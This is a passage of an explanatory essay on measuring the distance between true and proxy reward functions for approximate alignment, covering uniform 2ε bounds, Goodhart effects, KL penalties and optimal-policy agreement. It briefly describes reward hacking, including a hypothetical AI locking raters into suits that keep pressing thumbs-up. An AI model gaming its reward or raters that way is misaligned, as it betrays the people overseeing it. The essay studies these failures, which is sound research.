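# How to measure the distance between two objectives when defining approximate alignment

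## Objectives, policies and why "close" is ambiguous

An AI system is approximately aligned when its objective is close, but not identical, to the one people intended. Objectives rarely match exactly, because designers who write one by hand leave things out, and a system that infers its objective from examples ends up with an imperfect copy. Most practical claims about alignment are therefore claims about closeness, so "close" needs a definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an early definition of approximate alignment for trained models that run their own optimisation towards an internal objective. Such a model is approximately aligned if its objective and the training objective are "approximately the same function", up to the error that comes from representing the objective inside a network. The definition doesn't specify how to measure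 the distance between functions.

Researchers have since proposed several distances, and two objectives can be close under one and far apart under another. Most of these distances come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, and they use its model of decisions.

### The decision model

In an example slightly adapted from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), an automated driver, the agent, controls a parked car. The car has three possible states, which are parked, arrived and crashed. While it is parked, the agent has two actions, drive and stay. A transition function gives the probability that each action leads from one state to the next. In this example, driving has a 90% chance of ending in a safe arrival and a 10% chance of ending in a crash. A reward function assigns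 a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Arriving earns 10, crashing earns −50 and staying earns 0.

A policy is a rule saying how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. To judge a policy one adds up the rewards along a course of events, multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. (With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1.) This discounted sum is the return, and the score of a policy π is its expected return:

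J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The car example has only one step, so the discount has no effect. Driving has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and staying parked has 0, so driving is the optimal policy. Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so an agent that stays parked has a regret of 4.

If the road ices over and one trip in five ends in a crash, driving is worth −2 and the best policy is to stay. (The break-even point is one crash in six.) The reward function has not changed. Rewards determine behaviour only in combination with a transition function, and much of the disagreement over distances is about whether to include the transition function in the comparison.

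Alignment involves a true reward function R, which expresses what people want, and a proxy reward function R̂, which the agent has received or learned. The task is to measure how far R̂ is from R.

### Why subtracting the numbers fails

The obvious way to compare two rewards is to subtract one from the other at each step and measure the size of the difference, usually with the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this distance can be huge for two rewards that rank every policy the same way, and tiny for two that rank policies in reverse order.

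In the car example, multiplying the rewards by ten, to 100, 0 and −500, also multiplies every expected return by ten. The ranking of policies stays the same, yet the two sets of rewards are about 459 apart. Dividing the original rewards by 1,000 gives 0.01, 0 and −0.05. These are only about 0.1 away from their negatives, under which a crash is the best outcome and a safe arrival the worst.

Subtraction also misleads when both candidates are compared with the original reward. The shrunken negative is about 51 away from the original and the tenfold copy is 459 away, so a designer who used subtraction to pick the closer one would pick the one that rewards crashing.

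The size of a reward means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences, where the numbers are the wording and the preference ordering is the meaning. They draw on a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's preferences over gambles are consistent in a certain sense, a utility function can represent them, and multiplying that function by a positive number and adding a constant changes none of those preferences. Goals in ordinary language can also differ in wording but express similar preferences. Someone who resolves to eat out less and someone who resolves to cook at home more will judge most weeks in roughly the same way.

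One remedy is to put both objectives on a shared scale, so that they can be compared directly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does this in its simplest model, where 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best, for both the human and the agent. But a shared scale solves only the scaling problem. Two rewards may also differ by potential shaping, which rescaling cannot undo. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for some function Φ of the state, and never changes which policies are best.

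### Distance zero between different rewards

A useful distance should sometimes be zero between two different rewards. Such a distance is called a pseudometric. It satisfies d(x, x) = 0, symmetry, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric must also be positive between any two distinct objects. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) deliberately drops that last condition so that equivalent rewards are at distance zero. The practical reason, according to Muslimani and colleagues, is that a measure sensitive to rescaling or shaping will give different scores to rewards that do the same job, which makes the scores unreliable.

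The properties that remain are useful. Suppose each query to the true reward takes up a person's time. Gleave and colleagues point out that one can do the querying once, to build a stand-in reward within ε of the true one, and then compare every later candidate with the stand-in. By the triangle inequality, each measured distance differs from the candidate's distance to the true reward by at most ε.

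Symmetry is easier to doubt. People care about loss in true reward, which can change when the true and proxy rewards trade places. If the proxy is zero everywhere, an agent optimizing it has no reason to avoid anything and may do terribly by the true reward. If the true reward is zero everywhere instead, no behaviour loses anything. A pseudometric has to assign the same distance to both cases.

### Three outcomes

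A common way to evaluate a proxy without measuring its distance from the true reward is to train an agent on the proxy, then score the agent's behaviour by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of resources, and that a bad result doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Testing the proxy on a held-out set of cases takes fewer resources, but the results apply only to similar cases, and an agent that optimises the proxy tends to move away from those.

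An agent can also get a good result with the wrong objective. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach three states. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned to rank them A, C, B. It goes to A, so an observer sees nothing wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

With numbers attached, this makes a convenient test case for any notion of closeness:

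| Outcome | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |

The decision model has one state and three actions. Each action leads with certainty to one outcome, and then the episode ends. A policy consists of three probabilities, p(A), p(B) and p(C), which add up to 1. Its true expected return is p(A) + 0.6 p(B), and its expected return under the proxy is p(A) + 0.6 p(C). Both are highest when the agent always chooses A. The two objectives disagree only about B and C, and a difference of scale cannot explain that disagreement because both range from 0 to 1.

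Whether that makes them close depends partly on what one wants to do with the answer, and the choice of measure affects what can be proved. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor who watches a person learn a task and tries to infer the person's reward function. The paper assumes that the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and it evaluates the predictor's guesses in several ways. One measure sums the true reward lost by acting on each guess. When there is a single state, the simple strategy of guessing that only the learner's most recent action has any reward keeps this total over T steps to at most 1 plus the bound on the learner's own regret. Another measure takes the largest gap between guessed and true reward on any single action. The paper proves that, under this measure, for every prediction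 method there is some learner for which the total error grows in proportion to T, so the average error does not shrink to zero.

The predictor and the observations are the same in both cases, but changing the distance makes a trivial task impossible. A person who has settled on the best action no longer reveals much about the other actions, just as an agent that always goes to A reveals nothing about B and C.

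### The assumption that objectives are rewards

All of this assumes that both objectives can be written as reward functions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that the human has a reward function, though possibly one the human could not write down. For its provable tests, it also assumes that the robot chooses optimal actions for some reward function. This second assumption rules out no policy, because every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, but it lets a tester reason from the robot's reward to its behaviour in new situations.

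How strong is the first assumption? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exact conditions. Their starting point is a set of preferences over possible histories, and over gambles between histories. Four of the conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: the preferences must cover every pair, must not run in circles, must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and must allow a break-even gamble between a better and a worse outcome. The fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, says roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor and does nothing else. Preferences that meet all five conditions correspond to a reward on single steps, and that reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. (Shaping is no longer a free choice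 in this setting, because the preferences also cover histories that stop at different points.)

Some sensible instructions cannot be expressed as a reward on single steps. Abel and Ho restate an earlier theorem that in any finite environment, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can reproduce. For example, suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and is instructed to use the same hand in both. The returns of left-left and right-right add up to the same total as the returns of left-right and right-left, because each total counts the reward for every combination of room and hand exactly once. So the two obedient policies cannot both score higher than the two disobedient ones.

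*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes discounted rewards on single steps as the field's current default. It says the treatment of every later question depends on this default and recommends re-examining it from time to time. The distances between objectives also depend on it.

In applied work there is also a gap between the intended objective and the reward function that stands in for it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that use language models to write reward functions for simulated robots, and checks the benchmarks' own reference rewards against human judgement. On the walking and crawling tasks of one suite, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards, or rock in place, earned about as much. There were only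 two raters, both co-authors of the study, but hopping backwards is easy to tell from walking. A proxy at distance zero from such a reference reward would still differ from the objective the designers intended.

### Four choices behind any distance

Anyone who defines a distance between rewards has to decide which differences to ignore. Ignoring positive rescaling is uncontroversial, but opinions differ on what else to ignore. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) treats two rewards as similar to the extent that their sets of optimal policies overlap. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a stricter condition. For a distance to be small exactly when worst-case regret is small, it must be zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

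Closeness also depends on which situations count. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment when its regret, measured by the human's reward, is at most ε from every state in which the agent might start. This definition covers only that environment. Gleave and colleagues include steps that are impossible in the training environment, since these may become possible after deployment, just as a crash becomes more likely on an icy road.

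Which policies are compared also matters. If the agent is certain to end up at an optimal policy, the ranking of suboptimal policies may seem irrelevant. But an agent that learns while in use spends much of its time following suboptimal policies, and Muslimani and colleagues want a measure that can distinguish two rewards that have the same best policy but rank the others differently.

The last decision is whether to use the worst case or the average. Brown and colleagues use the worst case, bounding the regret in every state. Cross and colleagues, in their simplest model, require only that human and agent values differ on at most a fraction β of all states, however large the differences are. If β is 0.01, a proxy that matches the true values in 99 out of 100 states passes, even if the remaining state is a disaster that the proxy scores highest.

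## A uniform bound on the difference

A uniform bound avoids that problem by requiring the proxy to lie within ε of the true reward at every point. A proxy that assigns a badly wrong reward to even one disaster therefore fails. This is a strong requirement, but the resulting guarantee needs almost no other assumptions.

### The 2ε argument

Take a single choice first. Let R(x) be the true value of an option x and R̂(x) its value under the proxy, and suppose that |R(x) − R̂(x)| ≤ ε for every x. Call the truly best option x* and the option with the highest proxy score x̂. Then

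R(x̂) ≥ R̂(x̂) − ε ≥ R̂(x*) − ε ≥ R(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step uses only the fact that x̂ has the highest proxy score. In the worst case, the proxy score is ε too high for x̂ and ε too low for x*, so the regret can reach 2ε.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on agents that plan inside a learned model of the world, gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2ε and 0, while the proxy assigns ε to both. Each proxy reward is off by ε, and an agent that breaks the tie by choosing the second action loses 2ε. The loss can be almost as large without a tie. If the true rewards are 0.199 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 0.099 and 0.1, both errors are 0.1, and the agent chooses the second action and loses 0.199.

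The options can be anything, including whole policies. *COBALT* (2026), which trains language models to write code over several turns, applies the argument to policies. If two ways of scoring a policy never differ by more than ε, the best policy under one score is within 2ε of the best under the other, as measured by that other score.

The bound also holds however hard the agent optimises, because it already covers the options that a stronger optimiser would find and a weaker one would miss. This is the best reason to want uniform closeness in an alignment guarantee, since most other evidence about a proxy gets weaker as the system gets more capable.

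### Generalisation or approximation

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one often-told story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people started farming snakes to collect it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth concludes from the 2ε argument that such failures are about generalisation, not approximation. If maximising a proxy falls more than 2ε short of the optimum, the proxy must be off by more than ε somewhere. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he accepts small errors in a reward model, provided it is approximately correct everywhere. He worries that human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions. For example, an AI that optimises hard for ratings might lock the raters into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button, a disastrous outcome that would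 score very well.

His partner in the dialogue offers a counterexample. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards light, quick books. Those books were hardly exotic cases to which the metric had failed to generalise. The example is consistent with the theorem, because page count was never within a small ε of what he cared about. But the theorem only shows that the proxy is far off somewhere. Whether it is far off in unfamiliar cases is an empirical question, and here "generalisation" seems to be just another name for a bad approximation.

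Wentworth also notes that the proxy can sometimes be more wrong where both it and the true values are low. This is because the proof only requires that the proxy not overrate the option it selects or underrate the best one. If an option is truly worth 0.1 and the proxy scores it at −1,000, the error does no harm as long as a better option is available.

### Sequences of decisions

Over a sequence of decisions, the errors add up. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every step, then for every policy π

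|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

where Ĵ is the expected return under the proxy. Applying the 2ε argument to policies gives a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two returns differ by at most 1 and the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of it. With γ = 0.999, the regret bound rises to 20 and the highest possible return to 1,000, so the maximum loss is still 2%.

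This derivation doesn't use the transition function, so a proxy that is within 0.01 of the true objective on every step, including crashes, has the same guarantee when the road is icy.

The 2% can make the proxy look better than it is, though. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 on nearly every step whatever it does, and its choices only move its return between 50 and 51. Every policy it could follow then satisfies a bound of 2.

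For tasks that end after H steps, without discounting, Hε takes the place of ε/(1 − γ). *Dual-Frontier* adds a term for an agent that is also wrong about the dynamics. If rewards lie between 0 and B, and the agent's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε′ (for any set of next states), its estimate of a policy's return is off by at most

Hε + ½H(H − 1)Bε′

Over 100 steps with B = 1, a reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1. An error of 0.001 in the probabilities can contribute 4.95, because an error at one step affects all the steps after it. So an agent with a nearly perfect objective can still have high regret if it plans with a poor model.

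Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive a version for learned rewards that covers any change of policy, including changes that stop short of the optimum. They argue that a language model fine-tuned on example answers implicitly learns a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). They recover this reward by comparing the log-probability that the finished model gives each token with the log-probability from a checkpoint halfway through training. If further training then raises the proxy return by m, the true return rises by at least

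m − 2H‖R − R̂‖∞

where ‖R − R̂‖∞ is the largest difference on any step. The experiments allow answers of up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, with an error of 0.01 per token, the proxy return would have to rise by more than 20.48 before the formula guaranteed any true gain.

The evidence that the method works is a win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, a LLaMA-3.1-8B model trained on the recovered reward had a win rate of 60.6% against the ordinary fine-tuned version. This rate is an average over prompts, so it does not bound the error at the worst token.

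### Scale and harmless offsets

A bound of 0.01 is meaningless without a scale. Normalising both objectives to run from 0 to 1 provides one, but the result depends heavily on the endpoints. Suppose ordinary outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and a single catastrophe lies at −999. After normalisation, an ε of 0.01 equals 10 of the original units. The bound still excludes the catastrophe, but it no longer distinguishes between ordinary outcomes.

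Harmless offsets are a different problem, and an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much they can matter. A state of the world has an amount of happiness x and an amount of beauty y, both nonnegative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just x. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and is worth about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, a loss of about 2.4. The proxy's error is y, which can be as large as 4.25, so the 2ε bound is 8.5, more than the best state is worth. Adding 2.12 to the proxy everywhere changes no decision, but it halves the largest error and lowers the bound to about 4.25.

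Comparing optimality gaps removes such offsets altogether. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, studies a learner who sees one good answer to each question but never sees a reward. For a reward r, the gap of action a in context x is the amount by which a falls short of the best available action:

g_r(x, a) = sup_b r(x, b) − r(x, a)

The distance between two rewards r and s is the largest difference between their gaps:

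d_gap(r, s) = ‖g_r − g_s‖∞

This distance is a pseudometric, so two different rewards can be at distance zero. For example, if one reward is a point higher than another for every film on Fridays, the distance between them is zero, because the extra point never affects which film to watch.

The best action under the proxy has a proxy gap of 0, so its true gap, which is the regret, is at most d_gap. The distance d_gap is at most 2‖r − s‖∞, because the value of the best action and the value of a can each differ between r and s by at most ‖r − s‖∞. The new bound is therefore never worse than 2ε. In the example with happiness and beauty, it is about 2.4, which equals the actual loss.

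It also helps with the three outcomes A, B and C. There the true and proxy values differ by at most 0.6, so the uniform bound on regret is 1.2. The whole range is only 1, so the bound rules out nothing, even though the agent goes to A and has no regret at all. The gaps are more informative:

| Outcome | True gap | Proxy gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

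The distance is 0.6, which rules out the agent choosing C, where it would lose 1, but does not rule out B. If A becomes unreachable, the distance over the remaining two outcomes is still 0.6. The agent then chooses C and loses exactly 0.6.

The gap distance depends on scale, because doubling a reward doubles all its gaps, so Dewasurendra normalises them first. The distance also doesn't fully remove potential shaping when it is applied one step at a time. The term −Φ(s) is the same for every action and cancels, but γΦ(s′) depends on which state the action leads to. This matters for the token rewards above. Li and colleagues show that the finished model's log-probabilities are a shaped version of the task reward, so a step-by-step comparison would count the shaping as error.

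One can avoid this problem by treating whole policies as the actions and their returns as the rewards. Shaping shifts all returns from a given starting state by the same amount, so it no longer affects the distance. However, the distance now depends on the transition function, so a small distance in one environment doesn't guarantee a small one in another.

### Showing that the bound holds

A uniform bound is easy to use but very hard to establish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. They count more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, too many to check. Testing a sample gives only an average error, and catastrophe is still possible when two objectives nearly agree on most states.

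*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) connects the two kinds of error with a tilted average, which gives larger errors more weight as a parameter β grows. For an error e, the usual form is (1/β) log E[exp(βe²)]. Suppose 99 answers in 100 have no error and the last has an error of 1. The ordinary mean of the squared error is 0.01. The tilted average is about 0.54 at β = 10 and 0.95 at β = 100, and it approaches 1, the square of the largest error, as β grows.

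This varies continuously from average closeness to uniform closeness, but uniform closeness is just as hard to measure as before. A random sample of 50 answers has a 61% chance of missing the bad answer, and the estimate is then 0 for every β.

Dewasurendra lists the uniform metric as a limitation of the work because it is a stronger requirement than a metric that accounts for how often cases come up. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas (2025) instead looks for conditions under which a training distribution yields a reward model whose best policy has provably low regret.

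### Errors without a limit

Thomas Kwa objects that closeness everywhere is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. Suppose the proxy is R̂ = R + X, where R is the true value and X is the error, and that across the available options R and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. No ε bounds the error, because a normal distribution has no maximum. Yet among options with a proxy score of t, the average true value is t/5, so it grows without limit as t rises, even though most of a high score is error.

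The outcome depends on how fast extreme values of the error and the true value become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes thin out more slowly than any exponential. Assuming that error and true value are independent, Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting for ever higher proxy scores increases true value without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit. They also prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true value, the expected true value falls back to what it was before any selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that the optimisation achieves nothing.

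*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same mathematics, explains the difference. Among normally distributed values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also more than 5 above it. Extreme values are so improbable that a high total most likely comes from some error and some true value. With heavy tails, it most likely comes almost entirely from one of the two.

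The same problem affects a common safeguard, which is to penalise a model in training for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence between the two policies. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return and almost no KL divergence from the original. Their construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. When only the error is heavy-tailed, the true value of such policies ends up no higher than the original model's.

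In their 2024 experiments, the reward models looked mostly light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. The evidence from random token sequences was less clear for the same model. An adversarial search found inputs with higher scores, but they were very improbable. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

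Kwa's objection is logically sound, but it changes the standard for success. A uniform bound keeps the agent close to the best available option, whereas the light-tail theorem shows only that the true value keeps rising. In the normal example, selecting directly for true value would do far better than selecting for the proxy.

The theorem also depends heavily on independence, which a critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds implausible because proxies tend to fail in particular domains. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence seems to fail in practice. They think this explains why earlier experiments found that true reward fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models look light-tailed.

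The paper also gives an example of how fragile the result is. The distributions stay normal, but the error is zero whenever the true value lies outside the band from −1 to 1. The proxy is then exactly right about all the best options, but the highest scores come from mediocre options with large errors, so stronger selection no longer raises the expected true value without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the selected options cluster at the top of the band, but the conclusion is the same.) This cannot happen with a uniform bound, because the 2ε argument holds however the error relates to the true value.

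## Agreement on the best policies

A uniform bound also restricts how the proxy scores options that a good agent would never choose. If people care only about what the agent does, those scores seem irrelevant, and it should be enough for the proxy's best policy to be nearly the best under the true reward.

This view is common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert is maximising an unknown weighted sum of known features. It presents an algorithm that produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes imitating a demonstrator, which can be done with any reward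 that leads to the right behaviour, from finding out what the demonstrator cares about, which requires the right reward.

### ε-value alignment

Brown and colleagues turn the behavioural view into a definition. Write V^π_R(s) for the expected return of policy π from state s under reward R, and V*_R(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can get from s. Given the human's reward R, a policy π′ is ε-value aligned in environment E if and only if

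V*_R(s) − V^π′_R(s) ≤ ε for all s ∈ S

Here S is the set of all states in E, so the condition covers states where no episode begins and states the agent would never enter by itself. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

ε-value alignment is stricter than a bound on average regret. Suppose the parked car starts on an icy road one morning in a hundred and on a dry road otherwise. A policy that always drives has zero regret on the dry road. On the icy road, driving is worth −2 and staying is worth 0, so the policy's regret is 2. Its average regret is 0.02, but it is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 2.

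The definition applies to policies, so to extend it to a proxy reward R̂, Brown and colleagues assume that the agent takes only actions that are optimal under R̂. Let OPT(R) be the set of optimal policies for R. The agent is exactly aligned if OPT(R̂) ⊆ OPT(R), which means that every policy the agent might follow is also optimal under the human's reward R. Their alignment tests check for this kind of containment.

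### Identical sets, overlapping sets and bounded regret

The strictest way for two rewards to agree is to have identical sets of optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly when this happens in a given environment. It happens if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

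E[R̂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. To build such a proxy, one can pick any value ψ(s) for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they achieve it, and let every other action fall short by any amount. Potential shaping and positive rescaling are special cases.

This leaves a lot of freedom. With the three outcomes A, B and C, the proxy has to score A highest, but it can score B just below A and C at minus a million, or the other way round.

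A looser requirement is that the sets overlap, so that at least one policy is optimal for both rewards. One can also ignore the sets and bound the regret of the proxy's optimal policy, taking the worst one if there are several. These criteria disagree about some proxies for the three outcomes, whose true values are 1, 0.6 and 0:

| Proxy values of A, B, C | Identical sets? | Overlapping sets? | Largest regret |
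|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.6 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no | yes | 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | no | no | 0.4 |

The top row is the original test case. Both rewards have a single optimal policy, which is always to choose A, so the distance between the two objectives is zero by all three criteria. The largest difference between their values was 0.6.

Overlap between the sets of optimal policies is a poor guide to harm. The proxy in the bottom row shares no optimal policy with the true reward, yet optimizing it loses at most 0.4, while optimizing either of the two proxies above it can lose the whole range. Requiring identical sets is too strict when a proxy is nearly right. If two routes are truly worth 1 and 0.999 and the proxy swaps them, the sets have nothing in common, but the agent loses only 0.001. Bounded regret suits both cases because it limits the loss directly.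 A uniform bound implies bounded regret, by the 2ε argument, but the test case shows that the converse is false.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version of this criterion to construct bad proxies on purpose. Each proxy is wrong about only three transitions, the ones that a policy with a poor true return visits most. It adds a bonus to these transitions, set so that the proxy's optimal policy falls in the bottom quarter of true returns. The optimal policies for three such proxies were at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles, all worse than the experiment's reference policy at the 40th.

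### Ties

A constant reward is a hard case because every policy is optimal for it. Its set of optimal policies overlaps with that of any other reward, so a constant proxy passes an overlap test no matter what people want.

Excluding constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. The proxy with values 1, 0 and 1 isn't constant, but an agent that maximises it may choose C every time. Brown and colleagues deal with such cases by requiring each truly optimal action to have a strictly higher proxy value than every suboptimal one.

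Ties also prevent overlap from being a distance. If overlap meant distance zero, every reward would be at distance zero from the constant reward and so, by the triangle inequality, from every other reward. Bounded regret avoids this, but it isn't symmetric, as the earlier example of the all-zero reward showed.

The environment can also create ties. Gleave and colleagues imagine one that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards don't depend on the action, all policies have the same return, so any two such rewards have the same best policies.

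Ties also affect what an observer can infer from a policy. Someone who always takes the left of two paths may think the right one is worse, or may think both are equally good and go left out of habit. Skalse and colleagues therefore use optimal policies that take every optimal action with positive probability. Such a policy reveals the whole set of optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that no other way of breaking ties is guaranteed to do so.

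An observer who has to guess is safer assuming that only the left path is good, because an agent trained on that guess loses nothing. If the observer wrongly assumes a tie, the agent may go right and lose something. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) uses a similar heuristic, which picks the reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones.

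### The rollout method

One can estimate the regret of the proxy's best policy directly by training an agent on the proxy and scoring its behaviour by the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

Failed training can make a good proxy look bad, which is a false negative. A false positive occurs when the agent behaves well despite having the wrong reward, as in the test case. Gleave and colleagues also give an example on a three-by-three grid, where two rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best route includes a detour around a cliff under only one of the rewards. Rollouts on the grid without slipping therefore can't be used to distinguish the two rewards.

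One of their experiments shows how much the result depends on which agent does the rollout. They learned rewards in a simulated maze by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and an agent together. The agent trained alongside one of these rewards had a true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. A new agent trained on the finished reward got −27.3. With another variant of the method, the original agent got −5.05 and the new one got −30.7.

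Gleave and colleagues suggest the learned rewards were reasonable on the steps the first agent took, but not on the different steps a new agent takes. Anyone who had checked only the first agent would have approved both rewards.

### Best response, soft policies and full values

Abdel Sadek and colleagues put agreement on the best policy at the weak end of a scale. Over T steps, they score a predictor's guesses about a learner's reward in three ways, here for a single state:

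- Best-response distance adds up the true reward lost by taking the best action according to each guess.
- The middle measure compares softly rational policies, also called Boltzmann policies. Such a policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), so a higher β means more reliable choices. The measure is the KL divergence between the guess's policy and the true reward's policy.
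- Norm-based distance compares the values themselves, for example by the largest gap on any action.

For the test case with outcomes A, B and C, a single guess scores 0 on best response, about 0.089 on the middle measure with β = 1, and 0.6 on the largest gap.

The middle number has a concrete meaning. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the same penalty counts in the score, the regret from using the proxy is exactly the KL divergence divided by β. In the test case, the reference policy chooses at random and the penalty is the same for both rewards, so the regret equals the lost true value. At β = 1, the agent gets an average of 0.599 with the proxy and 0.688 with the true reward, a loss of 0.089. The loss falls to about 0.011 at β = 10 and 0.0002 at β = 20. The error about B and C harms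 a soft agent because the agent sometimes chooses them, and the harm disappears as its choices become more reliable.

What can be proved depends on the learner as well as on the measure:

| Measure | Learner whose average regret vanishes | Softly rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | guarantee proved | conjectured |
| KL between soft policies | impossible | conjectured |
| Largest gap | impossible | guarantee proved |

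Copying the most recent action also works with several states if the learner has vanishing regret. The predictor copies the last action taken in each state, and the best-response total is at most |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states and f(T) bounds the learner's regret.

The impossibility proof relies on a constant reward. Suppose the learner always chooses the same action. It has no regret if that action is the only valuable one or if the reward is constant, making all actions equally good. The predictor observes the same behaviour in both cases, but the two rewards have different values and different soft policies, so at every step its guess must be wrong about at least one of them.

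A softly rational learner reveals more because it sometimes chooses worse actions, and how often it does so shows how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the values from the logarithms of the observed frequencies. They have to fix the sum of the rewards in advance, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the learner's choices. If the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, the average error shrinks to zero.

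The result proved for the strongest measure already implies that the average best-response loss shrinks to zero, because by the 2ε argument, acting on a guess whose largest gap is ε loses at most 2ε. The weaker measures have only conjectures, which are about a better rate that doesn't deteriorate when the learner rarely chooses some action.

The paper states that if the total for the middle measure, KL divergence, is at most f(T), the best-response total is of the same order, but its derivation supports only the weaker order √(T·f(T)). This is still enough for the average loss to vanish when the average KL divergence does. Suppose two actions differ in true value by 0.1 and the guess swaps their values. With β = 1, the KL divergence is only 0.005, but an agent that always takes the best action according to the guess loses 0.1. Halving the gap halves this loss but roughly quarters the divergence.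 The divergence between soft policies can therefore be small even when an agent that optimises harder would have a much larger loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that knowing only the best action "might not be very useful in practice", because people may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in another environment.

### Whether a shallow measure is enough

The obvious objection to this notion of closeness is that the distance can be zero even when the proxy is badly wrong, as it is about B and C in the test case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such cases exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions, where the better action determines the whole ranking.

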